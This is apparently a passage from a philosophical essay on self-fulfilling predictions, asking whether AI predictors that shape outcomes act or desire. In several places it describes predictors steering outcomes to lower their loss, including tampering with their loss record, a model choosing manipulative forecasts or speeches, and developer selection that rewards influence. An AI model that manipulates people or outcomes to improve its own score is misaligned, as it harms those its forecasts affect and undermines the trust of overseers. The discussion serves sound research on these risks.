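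In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai objected that training might produce a network that runs its own search for a low recorded loss. Such a network, if capable enough, could tamper with the record. The objection limits Demski's argument to what training directly reinforces, since a trained network can also have habits that training never rewarded as such.

### When retraining does not settle

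Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem that retraining converges to a single stable model if the model's influence is weak enough. For one probability under the quadratic rule, "weak enough" means that the slope of the reaction curve stays between −1 and 1 everywhere. The founder's curve doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Stable points are easy to find for a single number, by drawing the curve and looking for the crossings, but harder to find for a model with thousands of adjustable parameters. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) credits Anagnostides and colleagues with a proof that finding a stable model under strong influence is PPAD-hard. Roughly, this means it is as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Retraining a large model may therefore cycle or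 wander without settling on a stable point.

Sometimes there is no fixed point for retraining to converge to, as when investors rescue every company with a forecast below 0.5. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the predictor says 90%, these patients get the extra care and about 20% of them die. A predictor retrained on that result predicts 20%, so the unit withholds the extra care, 90% die, and the cycle repeats. A score-maximising predictor would settle at exactly 70%, the most accurate prediction that doesn't trigger the extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.

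Randomising can restore a form of stability here, as the coin toss did for the rescued companies. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability guarantees to online algorithms, which update as each new result arrives. It covers cases with squared and logarithmic loss that earlier proofs didn't. These results show that some stable arrangement exists or that an algorithm can find one, but they don't determine which one it will find when there are several.

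In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that retraining converges to the direction of a "stable signal", the part of what the model predicts that doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item. The proof assumes that such a signal exists and that developers suitably limit how far the model's parameters can grow. The result then holds however strong the model's influence is compared with the signal. Hardt also uses the idea to explain why language models can remain stable when developers train them on text that other models wrote.

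The result concerns the direction of a model with many parameters, so it doesn't determine whether the founder gets 0.1 or 0.9. But where it applies, the starting point has no lasting effect on that direction. A predictor that ranks startups would come to rank them by something about the startups themselves, and its early forecasts would not affect the eventual ranking.

### The "Predictors as Agents" argument and its retraction

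*Predictors as Agents*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer interstice, argues that a predictor trained for accuracy must eventually settle on whichever self-consistent prediction is easiest to get right. In its example, a model receives video from a camera in an AI laboratory and outputs a probability distribution over what the camera will show next. Training reduces the mismatch between the model's predictions and the later footage. The researchers consult the model before they hire someone or choose a project, so its predictions affect the footage.

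A powerful enough model would learn that its predictions have this effect. To be accurate, it would then have to output a self-consistent prediction. A complicated environment would allow many of these, and the model would score better on some than others because some futures involve less randomness or take less computation to work out. The essay concludes that the model would output the self-consistent prediction with the best score.

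The essay's example is a dispute between two coworkers, Alice and Bob, who suspect each other of plotting. Bob asks the model what Alice will do. If it predicts that she will publicly denounce him, Bob spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he tries to make peace, and she supports him. According to the essay, the model would give whichever answer makes the future simpler to predict. At the extreme, a vastly superhuman model might find a speech that makes its listeners behave in a disastrous but highly predictable way.

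The author later put a retraction at the top of the essay. Suppose that the model gives the denunciation a probability of 70% and the reconciliation 30%, and shows Bob one scene drawn at random with those probabilities. Across many similar laboratories, about 70% of the footage will then show the denunciation. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the footage, which they already match. If the reconciliation is easier to predict, the model will have a good picture of it and a poor picture of the denunciation. More training will improve the picture of the denunciation but leave the probabilities at 70% and 30%.

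The original argument is wrong to infer from "the model would score better if B happened more often" that "training makes B more likely". The first claim can be true without the second, because this kind of training gives the model no credit for making B happen.

The model's 70% starting point still needs an explanation, and the retraction points to the model's learning bias. Neural networks usually learn simple patterns more readily than complex ones, so simpler self-consistent predictions should end up with more weight. This can make the selection systematic, since another network of the same design would probably favour the same predictions. But a scene that is simple in outline may be hard to predict in detail, so the favoured scene need not have the best score. Simplicity explains little in the founder's case, because 0.1 and 0.9 are about equally simple.

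The balance in the retraction is also easily disturbed, because every mixture of A and B reproduces itself and nothing brings the model back to 70% after a chance change. If the developers refit it each time to a limited batch of footage, the share of A will drift randomly until one scene has taken over. Starting from 70%, A has a 70% chance of taking over, by the same mathematics that applies to a gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers. The retraction's statement that the proportions may drift, probably towards A, allows for this.

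A small asymmetry turns the wandering into steady movement in one direction. In the discussion of John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy considered a predictor whose announcements of A come true 99% of the time and whose announcements of B always do. The predictor learns from the frequencies it observes and does not model its own influence on them. If it starts by announcing A 70% of the time, A happens 69.3% of the time. If its developers then refit it to each new set of results, A's share falls by 1% of its current value every round. After 69 rounds it is about 35%, and eventually the predictor announces only B.

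Kosoy's example qualifies the retraction. As the retraction says, B gains no advantage from having details that the model can easily predict. But B does gain an advantage if announcing B brings B about more reliably than announcing A brings A about, and no part of the system has to compare the two for this to happen.

The retraction covers predictors whose training moves them towards observed outcomes and does not reward them for influence. It leaves out several kinds of system that Hudson lists. A network may contain its own search, which picks the forecast with the highest expected score. A network trained only on historical records may behave this way when it first has influence, as Rubi and Johannes worried. Developers may also create powerful models by a method other than gradient training, or add a round of selection on top of it, for example by training many models and keeping the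 best.

That last practice can unintentionally undo a stop-gradient. Suppose the founder's upper self-consistent forecast were 0.95 instead of 0.9. Its expected loss would be about 0.05, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1. Suppose also that a company trains twenty copies of a predictor from different starting points, each on its own group of founders, and some settle at 0.1 and others at 0.95. If the company keeps the copies with the lowest loss, it will keep those that settled at 0.95, even though no copy ever received credit for influencing its founders. Treutlein and Hudson describe a similar problem with automated searches for better training methods, which would favour methods that exploit influence if the search scores them by total loss.

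### Drift and search in the Predict-O-Matic debate

In a short story published in October 2019, Demski described the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine for predicting anything. Maxwell responded two days later with a version that has no special awareness of itself. If its model of the world includes the machine, it includes it as one more object, like a stapler. Maxwell argued that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. While it is still computing a forecast, it has no access to what it will announce, so it can't check whether the forecast would still hold once announced.

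Evan Hubinger doubted that a machine would stay like this. A network that makes predictions and also models a prediction machine would store much the same information twice. Training favours simpler networks, he argued, so it should merge the two copies, and the machine would then identify itself with the object in its model. Maxwell replied that a file-compression program isn't especially good at compressing its own source code just because it "already knows about itself".

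Demski's objection set aside the question of self-awareness. He agreed that it matters whether a system deliberately turns its predictions into fixed points, but thought it a mistake to assume that other systems don't produce self-fulfilling prophecies. A person might often ask the machine what they will do next, and often do what it predicts. The predictions then make this person's behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns the new regularities, especially predictions that work well as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Neither is searching for a fixed point, but together they approach one. Demski added that a machine that anticipated this process would "jump ahead", so some of the convergence would happen inside its own computation. He therefore called the line between drifting to a fixed point and searching for one blurry.

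Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, accepts the main point and adds more cases, the simplest of which is repeated use. If people keep asking the machine the same question, and it accounts for their reaction to its last answer each time, its answers can move step by step to a fixed point. Two machines can do this together even if neither has a model of itself, as long as each receives the other's predictions. In the founder's case, one machine announces 0.4, the other then announces 0.31, the first announces 0.23, and they continue down to 0.1.

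The same descent can happen within a single forecast. Suppose the machine simulates itself, the simulated machine simulates itself, and so on until the innermost copy runs out of computing power and crashes. A crashed machine gives no answer, so the copy just above it predicts 0.4. The next copy up calculates what would happen if 0.4 were announced and predicts 0.31, and the one above that predicts 0.23. With enough layers, the outermost machine announces a number very close to 0.1.

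Maxwell's other case is a machine that believes some predictor, itself or another, is extremely reliable. It drafts a story of the future and revises it until it is plausible. A draft in which the reliable predictor gets something wrong is implausible, so the machine keeps revising until the forecast in the story matches what happens next in the story. Maxwell later admitted that this might not always work, since a revision that fixes one part of the story can make another part implausible.

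These cases support Demski on one point. The sequence 0.40, 0.31, 0.23 is the same whether it takes seven years of retraining or a second of computation, so it would be odd to call the slow version drift and the fast one something else. But there is a sharper distinction between reaching a self-consistent forecast and choosing among several. The bonus for the startup's success, for example, moves a score-maximising predictor to 1. A retrained predictor that starts at 0.4 still goes to 0.1, however large the bonus, because the recorded bonus doesn't vary with the forecast once the outcome is fixed. The nested simulation also still ends near 0.1, because each copy only works out what would follow the answer of the copy below it. A machine that first listed 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would need a further rule for picking one, and the bonus could affect that rule.

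Demski's example of the suggestible user is harder to classify. A bonus for one kind of behaviour would not change what the machine learns to predict, so in that respect the machine drifts. But its predictions concentrate on whatever the user most reliably carries out, as in Kosoy's example. If the user became better at following a different suggestion, the machine's predictions would gradually shift to it, even though the machine has never compared the two.

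## Whether settling on a forecast is an action

A predictor that announces 0.1 to the founder may be doing as many as three things: giving a forecast, giving 0.1 rather than 0.9, and making her startup likely to fail. People can do one of these without the others. A witness who identifies a man in court has spoken, and has named him rather than his brother, but she may not know that her testimony will bankrupt his employer. Whether bankrupting the employer is also something she did depends on the theory of action.

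### Intentional under some description

Donald Davidson, whose work is the basis of the modern causal theory, held that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, this is a single event that is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar", but alerting the burglar is still something the person did. Alvin Goldman counted two actions, one generating the other, and agreed that alerting the burglar was something the person did.

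On this account, making the founder's startup likely to fail is something the predictor did if announcing the forecast was intentional under at least one description, even if nothing inside the predictor represented the failure. Otherwise, the failure isn't the predictor's doing.

On the causal theory, an announcement is intentional if the right desire and belief cause it in the right way. Davidson, following Aristotle, thought of the desire and belief as premises of a practical syllogism, one giving the goal and the other a way of reaching it. The score-maximising predictor's goal is the lowest expected loss. A forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.05, and no other forecast has a lower one, so the predictor announces 1. Something in the predictor corresponds to each premise. If its estimates changed, the announcement could change, and if its programmers reversed the ranking so that it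 picked the forecast with the highest expected loss, it would announce about 0.56.

The words "in the right way" exclude flukes. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire caused the man's fall, but he didn't let go on purpose. Similarly, a predictor's search for the best forecast could overheat its processor, and the resulting fault could happen to make it print a 1.

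The case for calling the retrained predictor's output an action is weaker. The predictor stores the last success rate, say 0.31, and prints it. We could attribute to it the goal "state the last success rate", but no part of it ever combines that goal with different information to reach a different output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses this capacity to use attitudes as premises. It also reports Kim Sterelny's point that a *drive*, a simpler mechanism without representational content, sometimes explains behaviour as well as a desire would. The retrained predictor seems to have, at most, a drive to print the stored number.

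Davidson himself would probably have rejected both claims. He held that beliefs and desires require competence in a language, and these predictors can produce only numbers between 0 and 1.

Giving 0.1 *rather than* 0.9 needs a separate explanation. The score-maximising predictor announces 1 rather than 0.9 because 1 has the lower expected loss. The retrained predictor announces 0.1 rather than 0.9 because its first forecast was below 0.8, a fact about its history that its present state no longer records. McGinn, in *Action as Selection*, argues that every action is a selection among alternatives the agent has envisaged, so someone who decides on sushi also rejects pizza and curry. Ordinary causes don't select in this sense. This is a reasonable account of when an agent itself selects one option rather than another, though it seems too strict as a theory of all action, since a driver who brakes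 for a child hasn't reviewed her options. By this standard, the score-maximising predictor selects its forecast and the retrained predictor doesn't.

### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt objected that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is happening, not on what caused it. As Carter explains the account, behaviour is *purposive* when its course adjusts to make up for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and a purposive movement is an action only if the agent does the guiding. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, which is purposive but isn't something the person does. Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and touch nothing, but the driver is still guiding it as long as they are ready and able to steer or brake.

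Frankfurt thought spiders could act in this sense. A spider that walks across a table moves its legs, while a spider whose legs someone pulls with strings does not. He didn't think this contrast depended on reasons or intentions, which makes his account more promising for simple machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the spider's goal-directed activity between involuntary behaviour and intentional action.

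The retrained predictor does surprisingly well on the condition of purposiveness. Suppose it has settled at 0.1, and a vandal makes it announce 0.3 to the next group of founders. As the developers refit it, its forecasts fall to 0.22, 0.17 and 0.13, and continue towards 0.1. But the correction comes from the investors' reactions and the developers' refitting together. The predictor only copies the last success rate, which makes it like the pupil, or perhaps like a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

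The score-maximising predictor adjusts its forecast within its own computation. If investors became warier, so that a forecast of 1 produced only a 93% chance of success, the expected loss of that forecast would rise to 0.07 and the predictor would announce 0. It therefore guides its announcement, but this guidance protects its score rather than the startup. It would switch to a forecast that makes the startup likely to fail in order to reduce its expected loss by 0.02.

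The predictor can't guide what happens after it announces a forecast, just as a darts player can't guide the dart after she releases it. If it has announced 1 and the company loses its biggest customer the following week, it can do nothing. If it could issue a new forecast every week, it would be closer to the coasting driver, because it could respond to the bad news with whatever forecast now had the best expected score.

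According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, several defenders of the causal theory, including Alfred Mele and John Bishop, reply that their theory can explain guidance too. An intention might go on sustaining and correcting a movement after starting it. The dispute makes little difference to the two predictors' announcements, since the score-maximising predictor has the better claim to be acting on either account. It matters more for the outcome, because if the announcement is an action, Davidson's test counts the founder's fate as something the predictor did, while Frankfurt's gives a reason to treat most of what follows as a mere consequence.

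### The circle between action and desire

The case for the score-maximising predictor took for granted that its ranking of forecasts is a desire. If desires are dispositions to act, and actions are outputs that desires cause, the two definitions combine into this:

A predictor desires an outcome if it is disposed to give outputs that its desires cause and that bring the outcome about.

Someone can accept this sentence whether or not they already think the predictor has desires. As with the founder's forecasts, more than one answer is self-consistent, and the definitions don't determine which is right. The belief-mediated theory doesn't help, because it also defines desire by what the organism is disposed to *do*. This circularity is mostly harmless in the human case, since hardly anyone doubts that people act and want things.

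According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Morillo objects to action-based theories of desire on the grounds that desires explain actions in a non-trivial way, and so must be something independent of action. If wanting tea were only a disposition to make it, then "she made tea because she wanted some" would explain about as much as "the glass broke because it was fragile".

One way out of the circle is to define desire with a more minimal notion of action. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, describes a desire as basically a disposition to bring about its content, a wording that leaves out action altogether. Taken literally and applied to machines, it is very generous. A retrained predictor that starts at 0.4 is disposed to bring about the failure of most later founders, so it would count as wanting them to fail, and a river would count as wanting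 its delta. (The objection that a stutterer would count as wanting to stutter exploits the same generosity.)

Frankfurt's guidance is a stricter minimal notion of action, and it doesn't mention desire, so we could define a desire as a disposition to guide one's outputs towards an outcome. This definition excludes the river and probably the retrained predictor. But to say that something is "guided by the agent", we must be able to tell the agent apart from the agent's mechanisms. We can do this with the pupil, because the eye belongs to a person. In a predictor, any candidate for the agent is another mechanism, and it is hard to say why the search procedure should count as the agent and the printing routine should not.

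Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed another such notion, "minimal agency". An agent in this sense must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and have norms of its own that its activity serves. A bacterium qualifies because it has to keep itself alive. The score-maximising predictor apparently fails because its developers supplied the norm it serves. The minimal notions therefore classify the predictor differently, and anyone who uses one of them has to defend that choice on other grounds.

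The alternative is to define belief and desire in terms of each other. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition of this kind. On his definition, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true.

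Stalnaker's definition still contains the word "act", so we can't use it alone to decide which outputs are actions. We can instead start with outputs, without assuming that they are actions, and look for the beliefs and desires that would best make sense of them as a whole. The outputs that those beliefs and desires explain then count as actions. Definitions that refer to each other can work well. For example, "buyer" and "seller" are defined in terms of each other, but someone watching a market stall can easily tell which is which.

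The drawback is that several combinations of belief and desire may fit the same behavior. Suppose a predictor tells each of a hundred founders that their chance of success is 0.1, and about ten succeed. The predictor might believe that the chance is 0.1 and want to report it accurately. Or it might believe that its announcement will keep the chance at 0.1 and want startups to fail. These founders' results fit both explanations. Telling them apart would take other cases, such as a company whose only self-consistent forecast is 0.9. A predictor that wanted to be accurate would announce 0.9, while one that wanted startups to fail would announce something lower. So a verdict on one announcement depends on how the predictor would behave in many situations, some of which may never arise.

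A more radical response is to give up on analysing action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a number of philosophers, from Elizabeth Anscombe onwards, who argue that any attempt to build action out of simpler components must fail. If they are right, the problem of a circular definition doesn't arise, because action can't be defined that way. But this is little help with predictors, because people don't already recognise them as agents. For predictors, the joint definition seems the best option, because an investigator can at least test what it implies by varying the reaction curve and the question.

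### Picking, choosing and the founder's tie

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser distinguish choosing, where the agent prefers one option to the others, from picking, where it doesn't. The traditional example of having no preference is Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to go to either. Champagne (2015) notes in *Don't Be an Ass* that al-Ghazali had earlier imagined a man between two equally tempting dates and concluded that people must have some capacity to distinguish between similar things.

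The score-maximising predictor is in this position when forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same expected loss. Any bonus for one of the forecasts, however small, would break the tie. A small bonus usually doesn't settle the "hard cases" that *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses, in which reasons support each option but don't determine which to choose. Someone torn between medicine and music, for example, usually stays torn if the orchestra offers slightly more money.

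The retrained predictor never has more than one candidate forecast, so it never reaches a tie, and it neither picks nor chooses 0.1. This is better support for the view that its effect on the founder is a side effect than the comparison with an indifferent shopper, because the shopper had two tins in front of her.

A score-maximising predictor needs a way to break the tie. The table compares three, assuming a hundred founders and investors who react the same way whether the question is about success or failure.

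| Tie-break | Forecast when the question is about success | Forecast when the question is about failure | Startups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each founder | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | About 50 with either question |
| First forecast on the list | 0 | 0 | About 5, then about 95 |
| Whichever leads to fewer successes | 0 | 1 | About 5 with either question |

Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, treats the coin toss as *randomising*, which he distinguishes from picking, deferring and judging. *Why Be Random?* describes a familiar Bayesian picture on which randomising is rational only between options that look equally attractive, as the two extreme forecasts, 0 and 1, do here. The predictor that tosses a coin still has a reason to announce one of these extremes, since every other forecast scores worse. On the causal theory, its announcement can therefore be an action.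 But it has no reason to announce 0 rather than 1, and if a founder asked why she was one of the unlucky ones, the only answer would be that the coin landed that way.

Breaking ties by list order is a more realistic case. Many programs that search a list for the best value keep the first one they find when two are equal. If the list of forecasts starts at 0 and goes up, the predictor announces 0 to every founder, and about ninety-five of them fail. This is systematic, but like any bias towards small numbers, it has the opposite effect on the founders when the question is about failure instead of success.

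Philosophers disagree about whether this would be picking. Jon Elster suggested that when someone picks, a value-neutral feature of the situation, such as how noticeable an option is, leads them to it. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing, and he prefers to accept a separate power to break ties. *The Concept of Picking* allows for such a cause if it is unrelated to reasons. This seems the better account for machines, because every output of a program has a cause, so on Champagne's view no program could pick. The position of 0 on a list can cause a program to output it without being a reason to do so, because the position doesn't count in favour of any option.

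Computers can also break ties by accident. In the arithmetic that most programs use, 1 − 0.95 comes out as about 0.05000000000000004, slightly more than 0.05. A predictor that calculated its two losses as 0.05 and 1 − 0.95 would score 0 as better and announce it to every founder. The difference is only a rounding error, which a programmer could remove by writing the formula differently, but within the program the result looks like a choice because a difference in score determines it. Champagne considers the opposite case, in which a shopper treats two soup cans as equal although one is imperceptibly heavier.

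By contrast, a predictor that always breaks ties in favor of fewer successes has to represent what follows each announcement. When the wording of the question changes, it also has to change its answer to keep the founder's fate the same. If this tie-break is a preference, the predictor chooses by Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition. Heitzig's description of the selection as an act fits this predictor best. The preference would be extremely weak, because the predictor would drop it for any gain in score. But a shopper who buys fair-trade coffee only when it costs exactly the same as the other brand still prefers fair-trade coffee, and she would buy a lot of it if the prices were often equal.

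*The Act of Choice* argues that people often need to choose because they can't judge what is best, and that such choices differ from random picking because they frequently draw on the agent's abilities. None of the tie-breaks in the table is a choice of this kind, because the predictor has already judged the two forecasts equal and uses no further skill to decide which is better.

### Whether language models' outputs are actions

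Philosophers have asked whether language models, which only produce text, can have dispositions to act, and much the same question arises for the founder's predictor. Goldstein and Levinstein think that producing text gives a system enough scope to act. They see no reason why a person who did nothing but write text should lack beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had earlier played the responder.

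Their more recent evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other software. These systems break a job into parts, write the code, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. It is natural to describe them as believing things about the code, wanting to meet the user's specification and intending to follow the plan. The founder's predictor can do far less, since it can only give a number, once, and cannot then try something else.

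Goldstein and Levinstein also give as reasons for doubt that users set the agents' goals and that each session starts without memory of the last. Raphaël Millière has argued that current training produces only shallow tendencies, which shift with the prompt, and no real deliberation about norms. The objection about goals seems the weakest of these, because an employee who takes on a goal at her manager's request can still want to achieve it.

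Instability is a bigger problem, and potentially the most serious one according to Goldstein and Levinstein. Murray Shanahan and others have noted that slightly rewording a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the outputs as means to one end. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, and another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the varied outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence on dispositions to act is inconclusive and call for tests across many prompts. Asking the founder's question about failure instead of success is a small test of this kind. The predictor that goes by list order fails it, and the one that consistently leads to fewer successes passes.

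Frankish (2024) offers a more definite answer in *What are large language models doing?*, where he deliberately gives language models the benefit of the doubt. He adopts Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it lets us predict behaviour that we could not feasibly predict from knowledge of its design. Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 a series of questions about Balzac's wedding, including where the bride was that day and where an admirer should travel to see the town where he married. Anyone who assumed the model believed that Balzac married in Berdychiv could easily have predicted its answers.

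Frankish sees no grounds for saying that a language model wants to inform or persuade anyone, because it has no needs that communication would serve. He credits it with a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player responds to text as a cooperative speaker would. He compares this to a chess computer, which wants only to play chess. He therefore describes language models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with a great many beliefs and almost no desires. In his view, making moves in the chat game is the only kind of intentional action they perform.

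Frankish uses J. L. Austin's distinction between saying something, doing something *in* saying it (such as advising), and doing something *by* saying it (such as convincing). He denies that language models ever do the last of these. On his view, if a language model gave the founder's investors a forecast of 0.1, it would have made a move in the game and the investors would be discouraged, but the model would not have discouraged them. In Davidson's example, a person who alerts a burglar by accident has still alerted him, which suggests that the model would have discouraged the investors. The two views are compatible if Frankish means only that the model doesn't discourage investors *intentionally*.

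Dennett's test separates the founder's predictors quite sharply. Anyone who knows the last success rate can predict what the retrained predictor will announce, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds nothing. A score-maximising predictor with a detailed model of investors is harder to predict from its code. In an unfamiliar case, the practical way to predict its forecast would be to ask which one it would expect to score best. By Frankish's standard, it would have one desire, for a good score, and one kind of action, announcing forecasts.

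Frankish argues that a system with no needs has no desire to inform people, but a sceptic can ask why the same argument doesn't also rule out a desire to play the chat game or to get a good score. Frankish answers that beliefs alone don't motivate action, so an interpreter who wants to predict the system has to attribute some desire to it, and should attribute the least that predicts its behaviour. This rule is sensible, but it means the desire comes as much from the method of interpretation as from anything found in the machine.

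Part of Frankish's case is also out of date. He argued that people's words are connected to a wide range of other behaviour, which justifies crediting people with many more desires, while language models do nothing further with their words. Coding agents now use their own text to plan and carry out long tasks. But a predictor that only announces probabilities has no such range of behaviour, so the evidence for its desires has to come from which forecasts it gives and how they change with the circumstances.

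## Whether a disposition to select an outcome is a desire for it

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". But people also want things they aren't trying to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango when she has none in the house and doesn't feel like going to the shop. She isn't trying to get a mango, but she would if it were more convenient. Her case leads to the *simple dispositional theory*:

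To desire an outcome is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about.

In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) write that most philosophers since Hume have taken for granted something like the idea that desire is essentially a motivational state. They call this idea the main dogma about desire and observe that its supporters seldom defend it in detail.

If announcing a forecast counts as an action, the simple theory attributes desires as broadly as Pineda-Oliva's wording does, to every predictor that systematically settles on one self-consistent forecast. On this theory, the retrained predictor that starts at 0.4 wants founders to fail, and it also wants their landlords to lose tenants, since its forecasts reliably have that effect too. The predictor that breaks ties by list order wants startups to fail when someone asks about success and to thrive when someone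 asks about failure. These verdicts follow from the definition, which sets no condition on how the disposition arose or what the predictor represents.

The usual objection is that the simple theory counts mere tics as desires. A woman with a stutter is disposed to do something that results in stuttering, so according to the theory she wants to stutter. Like a stutter, the retrained predictor's tendency to end at 0.1 recurs in similar cases and comes from a mechanism that takes no account of the result.

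But another reason to deny that the woman wants to stutter is that she may dislike it. She may avoid difficult words or see a therapist. The predictor does nothing comparable to avoid 0.1, so this reason doesn't apply to it. Still, the predictor can lack a desire to avoid 0.1 without wanting it, just as a man who gets hiccups after lunch can not mind them without wanting to hiccup.

### Adding beliefs about means

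The *belief-mediated dispositional theory* excludes such tics. On this theory, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Janet is disposed to look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. The woman with the stutter has no such disposition. If she learned that coffee made her stutter worse, she wouldn't order one in order to stutter more.

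The encyclopedia credits Michael Smith with a particularly clear statement of this theory. Smith (1987) also contrasts desires with beliefs in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. If Janet believes there is a mango in the fridge, that belief tends to disappear when she sees the fridge is empty, but her desire for a mango tends to survive and disposes her to look elsewhere.

On Stalnaker's version, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes in full, what an agent wants depends on what its actions would tend to bring about if all its beliefs were true. Suppose a predictor wrongly believes that a forecast of 0.1 would lead investors to rescue the startup, because they love an underdog. It announces 0.1, and the startup probably fails. On the simple theory, this counts as a disposition to cause failure. On Smith's and Stalnaker's versions, the predictor could still want the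 startup to succeed. That is the better verdict, since the predictor is like someone who puts salt in her coffee from a jar labelled "sugar" without wanting salty coffee.

The two versions differ when an agent has no belief about means. Smith's version, as the encyclopedia presents it, requires a belief that the action is likely to produce the outcome. Stalnaker's requires only that the action would tend to produce the outcome if the agent's beliefs were true. Under Stalnaker's version, the retrained predictor can count as wanting to report the chance of success accurately, because it announces whatever number it stores, and the announcement would be accurate if that number were the true chance. This applies even in the round when it stores 0.31 and announcing that number lowers the chance to 0.23, since the condition is about what would happen if the stored number were true.

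This doesn't give the predictor a desire for startups to fail. The stored number contains no information about the effects of an announcement. It could be accurate in a world where investors ignore forecasts, where announcing 0.1 wouldn't help make the startup fail.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini emphasise that such theories require little internal structure in a system. On Stalnaker's view, they write, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. A desire for accurate reports in a retrained predictor would likewise require little internal structure.

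### Testing the predictors

On Smith's version, a predictor that wants a startup to succeed must represent how forecasts change the startup's chances. It must also be ready to change its forecast when that representation changes, so that the new forecast still promotes success according to the new representation. The clearest test is a case where what the predictor believes differs from what is true.

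Investors might reverse their reactions to forecasts, reacting to 0.1 as they used to react to 0.9, to 0 as they used to react to 1, and so on. In one trial, someone falsely tells the predictor that this has happened. In another, it has happened but nobody tells the predictor. For comparison, the table includes a success-seeking predictor, which announces whatever forecast it expects to give the startup the best chance of success.

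| Predictor | Usual investors | Usual investors, but the predictor is told they are contrary | Contrary investors, but the predictor isn't told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-seeking | Announces 1; chance becomes 0.95 | Announces 0; chance becomes 0.05 | Announces 1; chance becomes 0.05 |
| Score-maximising | Announces 0 or 1; chance becomes 0.05 or 0.95 | Announces about 0.475; chance becomes 0.39 | Announces 0 or 1; chance becomes 0.95 or 0.05 |
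| Retrained, settled at 0.1 | Announces 0.1; chance becomes 0.10 | Announces 0.1; chance becomes 0.10 | Announces 0.1, then 0.9, then 0.1; chance becomes 0.90, then 0.10, then 0.90 |

The success-seeking predictor clearly meets both requirements. Its forecast follows its beliefs about what will help the founder, even when those beliefs are wrong. When it receives the false news, it switches its forecast from 1 to 0 and harms the founder as a result.

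The score-maximising predictor also represents what would follow each forecast and changes its forecast when it hears the news, but the change doesn't fit a desire for the startup to succeed or to fail. If it wanted success, it would now announce 0, and if it wanted failure, 1. By its own estimate, either forecast would almost certainly be wrong, with an expected loss of 0.95. It announces about 0.475 because that has the lowest expected loss it can find, slightly under 0.25. So it passes the test for wanting a good score, but not for wanting anything to happen to the startup.

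A score-maximising predictor that only keeps a list of forecasts and their average scores has no model of investors, so the false news would not affect it. If investors really did turn contrary, it would adapt more slowly, moving towards the middle only after trying various forecasts and updating its list. On a theory as undemanding as Stalnaker's, the entries in the list could still count as beliefs about how to get a good score.

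The retrained predictor fails the first requirement because it stores nothing about the effects of a different forecast. When investors do turn contrary, refitting makes its forecasts swing between 0.1 and 0.9, all of them badly wrong. The predictor has lost its disposition to make startups fail although its design has not changed, so the disposition must have depended partly on the investors. A stutter, by contrast, mostly stays with the speaker when she talks to different people.

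Some philosophers think that even the belief-mediated theory sets too weak a condition for desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across. He doesn't want to hear music, doesn't enjoy turning radios on, and sees nothing good about it. If he would also look for a socket when a radio was unplugged, he would meet the theory's condition. According to Lauria and Deonna, Quinn's intuition is that the man still doesn't *desire* to turn on radios, because he sees no good in it. The score-maximising predictor pursues low expected losses in much the same way, and nothing in it represents low losses as good.

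Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that a favourable view of turning on radios wouldn't make the man easier to understand, since that view would be just as puzzling. They suggest that he lacks a wider set of dispositions, such as a disposition to make long-term plans or adopt policies. A predictor that answers one question and stops lacks those too. But it is hard to say whether Quinn's man has no desire or just a very odd one, so intuitions about him seem too uncertain to settle whether the predictor has a desire.

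### The tennis player's double fault

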